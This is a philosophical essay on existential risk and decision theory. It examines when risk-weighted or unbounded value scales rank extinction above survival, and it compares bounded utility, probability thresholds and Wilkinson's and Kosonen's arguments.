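Under ordinary expected utility, the long happy future contributes 10^−5 × 10^19 = 10^14 units and the miserable one subtracts 10^−7 × 10^19 = 10^12. The middling future adds about 10^11, so the total is about 9.9 × 10^13. The Happy Future Fund makes each of the three surviving futures about 1.00001 times as likely, which adds about a billion units. Saving a hundred young children for certain would add about 7,000 years of life. The Quiet End Foundation subtracts about a billion units and ranks last.

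### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Pettigrew then replaces ordinary expected utility with risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed. The theory is easiest to follow if we first build up an ordinary expected value from the worst outcome. Suppose a gamble has a 20% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 40 and a 30% chance of 100. The gambler is sure of at least 0, has an 80% chance of at least 40 more, and has a 30% chance of a further 60. The expected value is 0 + 0.8 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 50.

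Buchak's theory applies a function r to each of those chances before the multiplication. With r(p) = p², the 0.8 becomes 0.64 and the 0.3 becomes 0.09, so the gamble is worth 0.64 × 40 + 0.09 × 60 = 31. The function must be continuous and always rising, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Pettigrew uses functions of the form r(p) = p^k. A k above 1 represents risk aversion, and k = 1 gives ordinary expected utility.

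Pettigrew's example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species as much as the last. One nature reserve offers her 49 new species for certain. Another offers a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of none. The expected number is higher at the second reserve, but many people would think it reasonable to choose the first. Since Sheila values each species equally, explaining that choice takes something besides the values, and a k of just over 1.03 is enough. At k = 1.5, she would value the 50% chance of 100 species the same as about 35 species for certain, and a 10% chance of 100 the same as only about 3.

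### When extinction scores higher than survival

The effect on a severity scale is clearest with only two possible futures. Suppose survival has a chance p of leading to a good future worth 1 and otherwise leads to a future worth −m, while extinction is worth 0 for certain. Survival guarantees at least −m and has a chance p of an improvement of 1 + m, so its risk-weighted value is

−m + r(p)(1 + m).

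Extinction scores higher when this is below 0, that is, when r(p) < m / (1 + m). Under ordinary expected utility, r(p) is just p, so the chance of the bad future must exceed 1 / (1 + m). The table compares that threshold with the one for r(p) = p².

| Depth m | Threshold chance of the bad future, ordinary rule | Threshold with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | About 29% |
| 19 | 5% | About 2.5% |
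| 100 | About 1% | About 0.5% |
| 1,000 | About 0.1% | About 0.05% |

At large depths, this amount of caution halves the threshold. It also roughly halves the depth at which Risk B, the 0.1% chance of a worse-than-extinction outcome, would make extinction preferable. If Risk B were the only danger and survival otherwise led to the good future, the ordinary rule would favour extinction only at depths above 999, while the rule with r(p) = p² would favour it at depths above about 499.

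No such threshold exists on a scale that stops at extinction. The worst outcome also scores 0, like extinction, so m = 0 and survival is worth r(p), which is above 0 whenever the good future has any chance. The same holds in Pettigrew's larger model. If the miserable future scored 10^4, the same as extinction, the Quiet End Foundation would lower the chances of both better futures without any offsetting benefit. It would rank last for any function r that the theory allows, however risk-averse.

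The reversal requires an outcome ranked below extinction, but that outcome's value need not be negative. This is because adding the same constant to every outcome's value doesn't change how options rank, whether by risk-weighted or ordinary expected utility.

### Where Pettigrew's reversal comes from

In the full model, Pettigrew finds that the ranking of the three options reverses for k above 1.5, with the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. This is surprising at first, since the depth is only 1 and the miserable future has a probability of 1 in 10 million, whereas it needed a probability of 29% in the two-future case with p².

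At k = 1.5, the miserable future's weight rises by half, from 10^−7 to 1 − (1 − 10^−7)^1.5, or about 1.5 × 10^−7. The happy future's weight falls from 10^−5 to (10^−5)^1.5, or about 3.2 × 10^−8, which is about one three-hundredth of what it was. So the reversal comes much more from neglecting the small chance of a happy future than from extra concern about the small chance of a miserable one.

A deep enough outcome produces the same reversal without any aversion to risk. These are the depths at which the Quiet End Foundation draws level with doing nothing, calculated from Pettigrew's probabilities and his other values:

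| Exponent k | Depth needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary expected utility) | About 100 |
| 1.2 | About 10 |
| 1.4 | About 1.1 |
| 1.5 | About 0.4 |
| 2 | About 0.1 |

Each extra 0.2 in the exponent divides the weight on the happy future by ten, because that future has a probability of 10^−5. At first the required depth also falls by a factor of about ten, but it levels off near 0.1 because by then the middling future, which is almost certain, provides most of the remaining case for survival. A reader who rejects risk-weighting can still reach Pettigrew's ranking if they believe the miserable future is over a hundred times as bad as the happy one is good. Any scale without a lower limit faces the problem of disputes over numbers that large.

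Pettigrew finds that the result holds for k of at least 1.5, whatever the prior probability of extinction and whether a donation changes that probability by 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100. The result is less secure if the happy future contains goods with no equally bad counterpart, such as great art and science. The Happy Future Fund is then the better choice if those goods multiply the happy future's value by more than about 2.5 at k = 1.5, or about 8 at k = 1.6.

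The result depends heavily on the long happy future being very improbable, as it is in all these variations. Suppose both long futures were ten times as likely, so that the happy one had a chance of 1 in 10,000 and was still a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. At k = 1.5 the two charities would be almost exactly equally good, and if the long futures were any likelier, the Happy Future Fund would be the better choice. At k = 2 the charities are equally good when the happy future has a chance of about 1%. Many longtermists would put its chance well above 1%, so they could accept Pettigrew's decision rule and his depth of 1 and still favour preventing extinction.

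### Caution and severity look alike in a single gamble

The formula m = q / (1 − q) calculates depth, m, from the chance q of a good future that someone requires in a gamble. It assumes that the person follows ordinary expected utility. Someone who thinks the bad future is as bad as the good one is good, but who weights probabilities by r(p) = p², would require a 71% chance of the good future. The formula would then give a depth of 2.4 instead of 1.

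An analyst who then applied p² to the 2.4 would count the same caution twice. Extinction would rank above survival once the bad future had a 16% chance, although the person's own threshold is 29%. Pettigrew avoids this by calculating his values from years of life and their quality, not from gambles. Combining a severity scale with a cautious decision rule requires values that, like his, don't depend on gambles.

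*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024), the reply that follows Pettigrew's article in *The Monist*, uses a thought experiment to separate the two attitudes. Every civilisation has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia, worth 100, and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia, worth −100. All civilisations share the same fate. A cautious decision-maker with r(p) = p² values this gamble at −2, and so would prefer a planet's extinction, which is worth 0. Humanity can die out now, or it can wait for a technology with a 50% chance of working that could also prevent civilisation from arising on a second planet. Humanity goes extinct either way, so the options differ only in what happens to the second planet.

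In that case, waiting halves the chance of a dystopia, from 30% to 15%, but it also halves the chance of a utopia, from 70% to 35%. Squaring reduces the utopia's weight to a quarter, from 0.49 to about 0.12, while the dystopia's weight falls only by about half, from 0.51 to 0.28. Waiting therefore has a risk-weighted value of −15.5, worse than the −2 for dying out now.

Someone could follow the ordinary rule but value a dystopia at about −241, the figure that the gamble question would have produced. This person would also think the single-planet gamble slightly worse than extinction. But they would value dying out now at about −2.4 and waiting at about −1.2, so they would wait. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that wanting to avoid great suffering gives a reason to delay extinction here, while wanting to avoid great risks undermines that reason.

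### Whose attitude to risk should count

So far the argument applies only to donors who are averse to risk, but Pettigrew argues that it may apply to everyone. He imagines a climber who is leading a roped group of eight and must decide whether to cross a dangerous stretch without consulting the others. All eight agree on how good it would be to reach the summit and how bad it would be to get injured, but three are cautious enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that people who make risky decisions for others should give extra weight to the more cautious attitudes among them.

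Buchak's own, stricter principle is that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew considers this too strong, since a one-in-a-million chance that someone is extremely cautious would then decide the matter. A government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens would refuse the risk. He prefers to combine everyone's likely attitudes, giving extra weight to the cautious ones. Most people today are averse to risk, and he expects future populations to be similar, so the combined attitude may well be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

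Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that the climbing case supports this. If an attitude to risk is only a person's judgment about how to pursue their goals, it isn't part of their interests, and a stranger who wants to benefit them has little reason to adopt it. A duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent would explain the case better. It would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious the patient is.

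Their objection is stronger for future people, because our choices affect who will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have. In their example, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her settled thirties. The first child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk.

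Let the very happy life be worth 1, the very unhappy one −1 and the satisfactory one 0.1. By the first child's standards, with r(p) = p², the gamble is worth −0.5, so the mother should have waited. By the second child's standards, with r(p) = √p, the gamble is worth about 0.41, so she should have gone ahead sooner. Whichever child she has, she chose wrongly by that child's attitude to risk.

One possible solution is to judge each of the mother's options by the attitudes to risk of the people who would exist if she chose it. But suppose the odds of a happy life are the same in a suburb and in a city, life in the suburb is slightly better whatever happens, and city children grow up to love risk. Under this rule, the mother should move to the city because a child there would rate the gamble more highly, even though the prospect is otherwise worse.

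Pettigrew anticipates some of this difficulty. He suggests that if every population that might exist would reject a gamble, we should reject it even if we don't know which one will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think that this condition will rarely hold, and that the puzzles return even if all the populations are cautious, as long as some are more cautious than others. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that no known way of combining people's risk attitudes both gives acceptable results when the population can vary and respects those attitudes when the population is fixed.

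These objections seriously weaken the claim that everyone should decide cautiously on behalf of future people, but they don't affect a donor who is personally cautious. For that donor, the more important reply is about what else the money could do.

### Reducing the chance of misery directly

The Quiet End Foundation is a very inefficient way to prevent a miserable future. In Pettigrew's model, it raises the probability of extinction by 10^−5, which lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about 10^−12, or one ten-millionth as much. Nearly all of the added probability of extinction comes from the middling future.

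Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working on the threats themselves, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from a miserable future to a middling or happy one is better than shifting it to extinction. On Pettigrew's numbers, even a very weak direct approach could do more good. At k = 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation gains about 9 million risk-weighted units, while a programme that lowered the chance of the miserable future by one in a trillion, and did nothing else, would gain about 15 million.

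Pettigrew considers a version in which both charities also spend money on improving whatever future there is. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon overtakes the Quiet End Foundation. At k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead until that spending makes the happy future almost ten times as likely relative to the miserable one. But both charities still combine the improvements with work to prevent or hasten extinction, and a donor who fears the miserable future could fund the improvements alone.

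Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that nobody could bring about the painless, voluntary extinction that the model assumes, because everyone would have to stop having children. This is their answer to the possible objection that only extinction permanently rules out threats such as totalitarianism, which can otherwise always return. The realistic causes of extinction are war, a ruined climate or dangerous AI, and each could leave survivors in a worse world. In the model, an attempt that raised the chance of the miserable future by even one in a trillion would lose more than the Quiet End Foundation gains.

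## Scales with no lower limit

An unbounded scale has no worst possible score. The usual argument for one starts from the assumption that harms add up, so that twice as much suffering is twice as bad. If torturing one person makes the world worse by some amount, torturing a second person just as badly makes it worse by the same amount again, and so does torturing the billionth.

Suppose a scale has a floor at −10, and one galaxy full of misery already reaches it. Adding a second, identical galaxy would not change the score, and neither would rescuing its inhabitants. The rescue would count only if the first galaxy were empty or happy, which seems irrelevant to the people in the second. An additive scale without a floor gives the rescue the same value whatever the state of the first galaxy.

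In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) breaks this outlook into three claims. Impartiality means a life has the same value wherever and whenever someone lives it. Additivity means one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when the total value of its lives is at least as great. Expected value theory ranks risky options by expected value alone. Additivity doesn't settle how to value each life, so people who accept it can still give misery extra weight or set a positive critical level.

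A scale with no lower limit can still give every outcome a finite value, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest one. If the universe can hold only so much misery, there is a physical limit in practice, but nobody knows where it is.

### What a one-in-a-billion risk does to the total

On an unbounded scale, a worse-than-extinction outcome can be severe enough to offset any drop in its probability. Risk A is still a 2% chance of extinction, and the table shows how severe Risk B's outcome must be to match it.

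| Probability of Risk B | Break-even depth |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 |
| 0.001% | 1,999 |
| One in a billion | 19,999,999 |

Large populations can produce a depth of 20 million or more. Suppose the good future is ten billion happy people on Earth, and the bad one is a hundred million planets with ten billion people each, whose lives last as long and are as bad as the happy lives are good. The bad future's depth is 100 million. If its probability is one in a billion, its expected loss is 0.1, five times that of Risk A.

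That result compares misery across a galaxy with happiness on one planet. If people in the good future also settle a hundred million planets, the unit of measurement grows by the same factor and the depth drops to 1, which makes a one-in-a-billion risk negligible. Anyone who allows suffering to scale up with technology needs a reason not to allow the same for happiness.

Very large depths that pass this check dominate the calculation. Suppose a planner adds up Risk A, which contributes 0.02, Risk B, which has a probability of 0.1% and a depth of 19 and contributes another 0.02, and a one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome with a depth of a billion, which contributes about 1. The last item makes up 96% of the total of 1.04. If its probability is instead one in a trillion, it contributes 0.001 and the total falls to 0.041. I know of no forecasting method precise enough to distinguish those two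 probabilities, so the total depends mostly on the number with the least evidence.

### Is preventing extinction good on balance?

Published estimates of the value of preventing extinction have the same weakness. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) place most of the future's expected value or disvalue in scenarios where our descendants settle space. They think those descendants will tend to have values we would endorse on reflection, and the technology to act on them. If humanity dies out, other beings may settle space instead and do worse. Our descendants might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere.

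To estimate roughly how much suffering our descendants would relieve and cause, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that those descendants will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on the opposite. Critics consider this too optimistic, partly because well-meaning people might spread life, and suffering with it. Lowering the ratio to 10 and keeping every other step reverses the result, so that our descendants cause more suffering than they relieve, and nobody has data that could show which ratio is more accurate.

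The argument about other beings also depends on guesses. Someone who thinks human settlement of space would be bad on balance would still see preventing extinction as helpful if p × x is greater than 1, where p is the probability that others would replace us and x is how many times as much harm they would do. At a 10% chance of replacement, the others would have to do more than ten times as much harm. Latecomers would also reach less of the universe, so they would have to be even worse to do that much harm.

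Wild animals are another example. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that people spread wildlife to a million planets like Earth. In expectation, that is as much wildlife as Earth has now. Anyone who thinks most wild animals have bad lives would have to give this remote possibility as much weight as all the habitat humans might otherwise clear on Earth.

Pilz, Bergman and colleagues wrote a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz as an exercise in arguing the other side. One contributor states that whether human survival is good in expectation depends mainly on the very good and very bad extremes. An AI that deliberately pursued value or disvalue could create far more of it than one that produced it as a side effect. The contributor finds it very hard to imagine an AI that deliberately pursues disvalue, and so concludes, against the assigned side, that human survival is probably good in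 expectation.

In a made-up calculation of that kind, the best futures are worth a billion and have a probability of one in a thousand, while the worst are worth minus a billion and have a probability of one in ten thousand. They contribute +1,000,000 and −100,000 to the expected value, so ordinary futures worth 1 or 2 make no practical difference. If suffering is given ten times the weight of happiness, the top of MacAskill's range, the two extremes cancel out exactly. At a weight of 20, they total −1,000,000.

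In some models of the future, remote possibilities don't dominate the expected value so easily. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* considers 20 combinations of extinction risk over time and growth in value. In all of them, the total value of reducing the risk is finite, however far ahead the calculation runs. For example, suppose each century is worth 1 and carries a 1% risk of extinction. The expected value of all future centuries is then 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99. If value also grew by 2% a century, the sum would grow without limit.

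Rethink Priorities infers that a tiny credence in one scenario won't overshadow the rest. I think finite values alone guarantee less than that. They prevent a scenario from dominating at *every* credence above zero, but a scenario with a value of a trillion still adds a million to the total at a credence of one in a million.

Ignorance about whether the future will be good or bad overall can also weaken the case for preventing extinction. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, finds that a strong form of this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than funding certain global health charities. Treating the good and bad extremes as cancelling out is not always a mathematically valid way to handle such ignorance.

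### An average that depends on where the counting stops

Imagine tossing a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the future has a size of 2ⁿ, and one more toss decides whether it is good (+2ⁿ) or bad (−2ⁿ). The chance of needing exactly n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so each good outcome adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ × 1/2 = 1/2 to the average, and each bad one subtracts 1/2. The sum therefore depends on how many of each the calculation includes:

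| Best outcome included | Worst outcome included | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| +2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | −2¹⁰ | 0 |
| +2²⁰ (about a million) | −2¹⁰ | +5 |
| +2¹⁰ | −2²⁰ | −5 |
| +2³⁰ (about a billion) | −2²⁰ | +5 |

If the good side always runs ten tosses further than the bad side, the answer stays at +5 no matter how far out we set both limits. The game has no expected value, even though every outcome is finite.

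Wilkinson uses two established examples from decision theory. In the Pasadena game, the contributions are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. In that order they approach about 0.69. Taking two losses after every gain gives about 0.35, and other orders give any total at all. In the Agnesi game, every value v is possible, with probability density

p(v) = 1 / (π(1 + v²)).

The curve is symmetric around 0, so cutting it off at −L and +L gives an average of 0. Cutting it off at −L and +2L instead gives an average of about 0.22 for any large L.

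If the coin game's bad outcomes all counted as 0, as on a scale that stops at extinction, its good outcomes would make the expected value infinite. Two options with infinite expected values are no easier to compare, so a lower limit alone would not solve the problem.

### Why the real future might be like this

Wilkinson first considers a quick argument that someone might play a Pasadena game one day, and that any probability of this above zero leaves the whole future without an expected value. He doesn't find it compelling, since we may know that nobody will ever play one. His better argument uses a model of life in the very distant future, too far ahead for our evidence to support any specific predictions.

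In the model, life exists in separate clusters, such as settled galaxies. The expansion of the universe eventually carries them so far apart that nothing in one can affect another, so no ordinary disaster can destroy them all. Each cluster has some chance of dying out in a given year and some chance of founding another. Total value is proportional to the number of cluster-years, and an average cluster-year is equally likely to be good or bad.

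Suppose each cluster has a 1% chance per year of dying out, so it lasts 100 years on average. If each also has a 0.9% chance per year of founding another, the expected total for one cluster and all its descendants is 1 / (0.01 − 0.009) = 1,000 cluster-years. If the chance of founding another is 0.99%, the expected total is 10,000. When the two chances are equal, the clusters still die out eventually, but the expected total is infinite. Wilkinson assumes that founding is at least as likely as dying out. If it is strictly more likely, the clusters might never die out, which brings in the infinite outcomes he wants to set aside, so the equal case suits his purposes better.

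An infinite expected number of cluster-years doesn't require exact balance, which might seem too great a coincidence. Someone who spreads their credence evenly over rates close to balance also gets an infinite expectation, because the rates nearest to balance contribute so much to it.

Wilkinson replaces the model's complicated distribution with a simpler one that he calls the Aquila game:

p(v) = a / (b + |v|^(3/2)), where a and b are positive constants.

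The distribution has heavier tails than the coin game. Far from the centre, outcomes are still a tenth as likely to pass a threshold 100 times as high. Each hundredfold increase in size therefore adds about ten times as much to the expected-value calculation as the one before, on both the good and bad sides.

Wilkinson grants that the model may be wrong, because endless growth may be physically impossible or some exotic event could destroy every cluster at once. But unless we *know* that it is wrong, it keeps some probability, and even a tiny chance of the Aquila game leaves the average for the whole prospect undefined. He also thinks that good futures are likelier than bad ones, which makes the distribution lopsided, but the average is still undefined while both tails remain.

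The argument's weight depends on whether very speculative physics deserves a probability above zero, and I find it hard to say that it deserves exactly zero. I also find it hard to accept that such a simple model should stop us from comparing anything, and Wilkinson agrees that this conclusion is absurd.

### Wilkinson's remedy and what it costs

The absurd results extend even to trivial choices. Someone choosing between two cereals may face exactly the same prospects for the distant future with either. Expected value theory can't rank the options as equally good, because neither has an expected value. It also can't rank saving a child's life above doing nothing.

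One existing fix pairs the outcomes of two options in order from worst to best and averages the differences within the pairs. If saving the child improves every outcome by s, the average difference is s, and the rescue ranks higher. But the method fails when an option changes the probability of extinction. If the alternative is a guaranteed value of 0, the differences are the values of the original game, so their average is still undefined. Another fix uses the average result over many repetitions, but in the Aquila game that average never converges.

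Wilkinson favours Invariant Value Theory, which cuts the same small probability off both ends of an option's distribution, averages what remains, and then shrinks the cut towards zero. If the average approaches a limit, that limit is the option's value. The coin, Agnesi and Aquila games all have a value of 0 under this method. For lopsided games, he lines up two options and applies the equal cuts to the differences between them.

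The equal cuts may look arbitrary, since cutting twice as much probability from the good end of the coin game as from the bad end would remove one more good outcome and give −1/2. Wilkinson argues that only equal cuts give every symmetric gamble the value at its centre, which seems right for anyone neutral about risk. The method also violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should never change which of them is better. He replies that any theory that keeps Independence here must give up something else that is very plausible.

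The practical problem is larger. Suppose a campaign would change the coin game's final toss from 50–50 to 51–49 in favour of good outcomes. Each possible size now adds 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so the first 50,000 sizes add up to about 1,000, and the total keeps growing as more are included. The campaign therefore ranks above any finite benefit to people alive today, and so would a campaign that shifted the odds by a billionth as much.

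The conclusion about preventing extinction is equally extreme. Any increase in the chance of survival outweighs every finite present benefit if the future leans towards good, is worse than any finite present harm if it leans towards bad, and is worth nothing if the two are exactly balanced. Changing the estimated share of good futures from 49.9% to 50.1% would therefore reverse the conclusion. Wilkinson finds the priority of the distant future surprising, but suspects that no faithful extension of expected value theory can avoid it.

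The alternative is to give up neutrality about risk. A decision-maker can shrink extreme values before averaging them, and Pettigrew's weighting of bad outcomes belongs to the same broad family. Wilkinson illustrates the idea with square roots, which would still leave the Aquila game's average undefined, but cube roots would work. An outcome of −1,000,000 would then count as −100, and an outcome eight times as bad would count as −200. The scale would still have no floor, but twice as much suffering would no longer count as twice as bad, and keeping that proportion was the reason for wanting an unbounded scale. Utility with limits at both ends would also solve the problem, with a similar drawback.

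### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists had a similar argument over a heavy tail of bad outcomes. In 2009 Martin Weitzman published what he called a dismal theorem. Nobody knows exactly how much the planet warms for a given increase in carbon dioxide, and limited observations can't rule out extreme values. Weitzman showed that this uncertainty can leave a heavy tail of catastrophes. If the harm from lost consumption also grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss is infinite.

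An example shows how the two conditions work together. Let c be the fraction of today's consumption that remains, and let the loss be 1/c − 1. Losing half of consumption then counts as 1, and losing all but a thousandth counts as 999. Suppose, very pessimistically, that every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If consumption can't fall below a thousandth of today's level, the expected loss is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. If it can fall to a millionth, the expected loss is about 13.8. If there is no minimum, the expected loss is infinite.

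Weitzman's tail runs in only one direction, so his expected loss is infinite rather than undefined. This seems to imply that society should spend almost anything on prevention. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only under special conditions. A society that valued consumption this way would pay almost everything to avoid the tiniest chance of losing it all, from any cause, and no society does. Robert Pindyck showed that the expected loss becomes finite if the value of an extra unit of consumption is capped when consumption is near zero. Weitzman himself capped the loss, using a figure for what people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, and acknowledged that the results remained sensitive to that figure.

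These caps are easier to defend in climate economics than in catastrophe severity scales. A model that measures harm by lost consumption has an obvious worst case, in which nobody is left to consume anything. But someone who thinks a miserable future would be far worse than an empty one has no reason to accept a cap at extinction.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another way to stop remote possibilities from dominating the planner's decisions is to ignore them. The planner picks a threshold, say one in a million, and treats any less likely outcome as impossible. Risk B would still count at a probability of 0.1% or 0.001%, but the planner would ignore it at one in a billion, even with a depth of a trillion. People seem to do something like this when they ignore the chance of being hit by a meteorite as they cross a road.

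The threshold of one in a million is hard to justify, because nothing special happens at that probability to explain why the recorded loss should drop to 0 below it. For an outcome with a depth of a billion, the expected loss is about 1,100 at a probability of 1.1 in a million, but it is recorded as 0 at 0.9 in a million. A slight change to a guessed probability could therefore move the outcome from the top of a list of priorities to the bottom.

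The rule's result also depends on how the planner divides up the outcomes. A 0.001% chance of a permanent, miserable dictatorship is ten times the threshold. But if the planner lists the dictatorship separately for each of the next hundred years in which it might begin, each entry has a probability of about one in ten million, and the rule excludes all of them. It can exclude even ordinary events if they are described in enough detail, because any complete description of how the future might go is extremely improbable.

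A better version of the rule is to rank outcomes from worst to best and leave out the worst millionth and the best millionth of the total probability. Splitting an outcome into a hundred entries then makes no difference. This is Wilkinson's equal cut, except that the cut stays at a fixed size instead of shrinking to zero. It gives even the Aquila game a finite value.

The choice of threshold still matters a lot. In a lopsided Aquila game, lowering it from one in a million to one in a billion makes the value about a thousand times as large. Two policies that differ only in the ignored part get the same score, even if one adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a galaxy of torture and has no compensating advantage.

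Small risks can also add up across decisions. If a million independent projects each carry a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and each planner ignores it, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. A planner could account for the combined risk by judging all the projects together, but someone would have to decide which projects to include.

The Center for Reducing Suffering, which researches s-risks, argues that this debate matters less to its cause than people assume, because s-risks are not so improbable. They could come about in many unrelated ways, including some that nobody has thought of yet, so their combined probability may be substantial even if each scenario is unlikely. The organisation also cites factory farming as a precedent for enormous suffering that arises as a by-product of other aims.

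The arithmetic supports the first point if there are enough scenarios and none is too unlikely. A hundred mutually exclusive scenarios with a probability of one in 100,000 each add up to 0.1%, the probability of Risk B, but at one in a billion each they add up to only one in ten million. Factory farming shows that people will tolerate suffering on a vast scale when it is convenient, which makes some future s-risk more believable. But it is little evidence that such suffering would outweigh everything good in the same future, as it must for the outcome to rank below extinction.

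Even when the total probability of worse-than-extinction outcomes isn't tiny, the rarest of them can dominate the expected loss. Suppose the chance of a worse-than-extinction outcome is 0.1%, and that 999 in 1,000 of those outcomes have a depth of 10 while the remaining one has a depth of a million. The common kind contributes about 0.011 to the expected loss, which is less than Risk A does. The rare kind has a probability of one in a million and contributes about 1. A planner who accepts the Center's argument can take s-risks seriously without relying on tiny probabilities, but would still have to decide whether to count the one-in-a-million outcome.

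## Scales with a lower limit

A lower limit stops rare outcomes from dominating the expected loss. With a limit of −10, no loss can exceed 11, so a one-in-a-million outcome adds at most 0.000011, however bad it is.

Truncation, as in the EQ-5D's floor at −1, counts misery in full down to the floor and ignores everything beyond it. The alternative is a curve that flattens towards the floor without reaching it, so that each extra unit of misery counts for less than the one before. One such curve is

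value = −F(1 − e^(−m/F)),

where −F is the floor, e is about 2.718 and m is the depth the outcome would have if harms simply added up. When m is small, the value is close to −m. When m equals F, a little extra misery counts for 37% of its full weight. The table uses a floor of −10 and a probability of 0.1%, as in Risk B.

| m | Value, truncation | Value, curve | Risk B's expected loss, curve |
|---|---|---|---|
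| 1 | −1 | −0.95 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | −10 | −6.3 | 0.0073 |
| 19 | −10 | −8.5 | 0.0095 |
| 100 | −10 | −9.9995 | 0.0110 |

Without a floor, Risk A's 2% chance of extinction has an expected loss of 0.02, and Risk B matches it when m is 19. On the curve, an m of 19 gives Risk B less than half that expected loss, and no value of m can raise it above 0.011. Risk B can overtake Risk A only if F exceeds 19. Even then, the two risks break even at a higher m than they do without a floor: about 60 if F is 20, about 26 if F is 40 and about 21 if F is 100. Anyone who chooses a floor of −15 will therefore rank Risk A above Risk B, given their probabilities, however bad Risk B's outcome is.

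Gambles are a good way to test whether a floor is acceptable. Someone with a floor at −10 would choose a gamble over certain extinction whenever the chance of the good future was above 10/11 (about 91%), even if losing meant the worst suffering physically possible. Someone who would refuse that gamble however good the odds has no floor.

As with the values in Pettigrew's model, the m in the formula has to come from something other than gambles, such as how many people suffer and for how long. Otherwise the flattening would count twice.

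### Muggers, devils and the case for a floor

The main argument for bounded utility is that without a bound, tiny chances of enormous stakes can determine every decision. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discusses Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to help a quadrillion orphans in another dimension. Pascal thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But if value adds up without limit, the stranger can keep raising the number of orphans until paying has the higher expected value.

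A threat to torture the orphans works the same way on a scale without a floor. With a floor at −10, a threat with a probability of one in a trillion has an expected loss of at most 11 trillionths, however many victims the mugger names. Kosonen notes that a bounded scale limits what Pascal would pay but doesn't reduce it to zero, and that a mugger who kept coming back might still take everything he has.

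Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* also describes a devil who visits someone with a year left to live. The devil offers ten happy years with a probability of 99.9%, and immediate death otherwise. Then he offers a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the chance of surviving is less than one in 10^21.

With an upper limit on value, the person eventually refuses, because ten times as many years no longer add enough value to make up for the extra risk. With a lower limit, the corresponding choice is much less appealing. Suppose a planner must choose between a 10.01% chance of an outcome with an m of 100 and a 10% chance of one with an m of 1,000, with extinction otherwise. On the curve with a floor at −10, their expected values are −1.00095 and −1.00000, so the planner chooses the second option, accepting ten times as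 much misery to make it about a thousandth less likely.

A second argument for a lower limit relies on Continuity, a standard condition of expected utility theory. It requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a mixture of X with a small enough chance of Z is still better than Y. Let X be the good future and Y extinction. If the scale has no lower limit, Z can be a gamble with a 1/2 chance of −2, a 1/4 chance of −4, a 1/8 chance of −8 and so on. Each possibility contributes −1 to the expected value, so the total is minus infinity. Any chance of Z, however small, therefore makes the mixture worse than extinction, which violates Continuity.

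Kosonen uses arguments of this kind to show that the usual axioms require limits on utility. Someone who wants an unbounded scale can drop Continuity or apply the axioms only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. They would then need another rule for gambles like Z, including those whose expected value is undefined.

### Better for no one and worse for Alice

Kosonen's main result is that bounded utility conflicts with Ex Ante Pareto when value is additive. Under this very modest principle, one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

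The theory she tests ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. It ranks risky prospects by applying a bounded curve to each possible sum and averaging the results. In this example, adapted from one of hers, the curve has a floor at −10 and the units of welfare are arbitrary. A crowd of strangers has an even chance of a total welfare of −20 or 0, whatever the planner does. The two plans affect only Alice.

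| | Crowd at −20 | Crowd at 0 | Average value on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Alice at 0 | Alice at −3 | −5.6 |
| Plan 2 | Alice at −3 | Alice at −2 | −5.4 |

Plan 1 gives Alice an even chance of 0 or −3, and Plan 2 gives her an even chance of −2 or −3. Plan 1 is better for her whatever her attitude to risk, and the crowd fares the same under both. But Plan 2 has the higher value on the curve. Plan 1 helps Alice when the crowd is suffering, where the curve is so flat that relieving three units of her misery adds less value than relieving one unit when the crowd is fine, as Plan 2 does.

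A lower floor only increases the size of the crowd needed for the same reversal. If the floor is far below anything Alice alone could suffer, the reversal happens once the crowd's misery exceeds about 1.1 times F.

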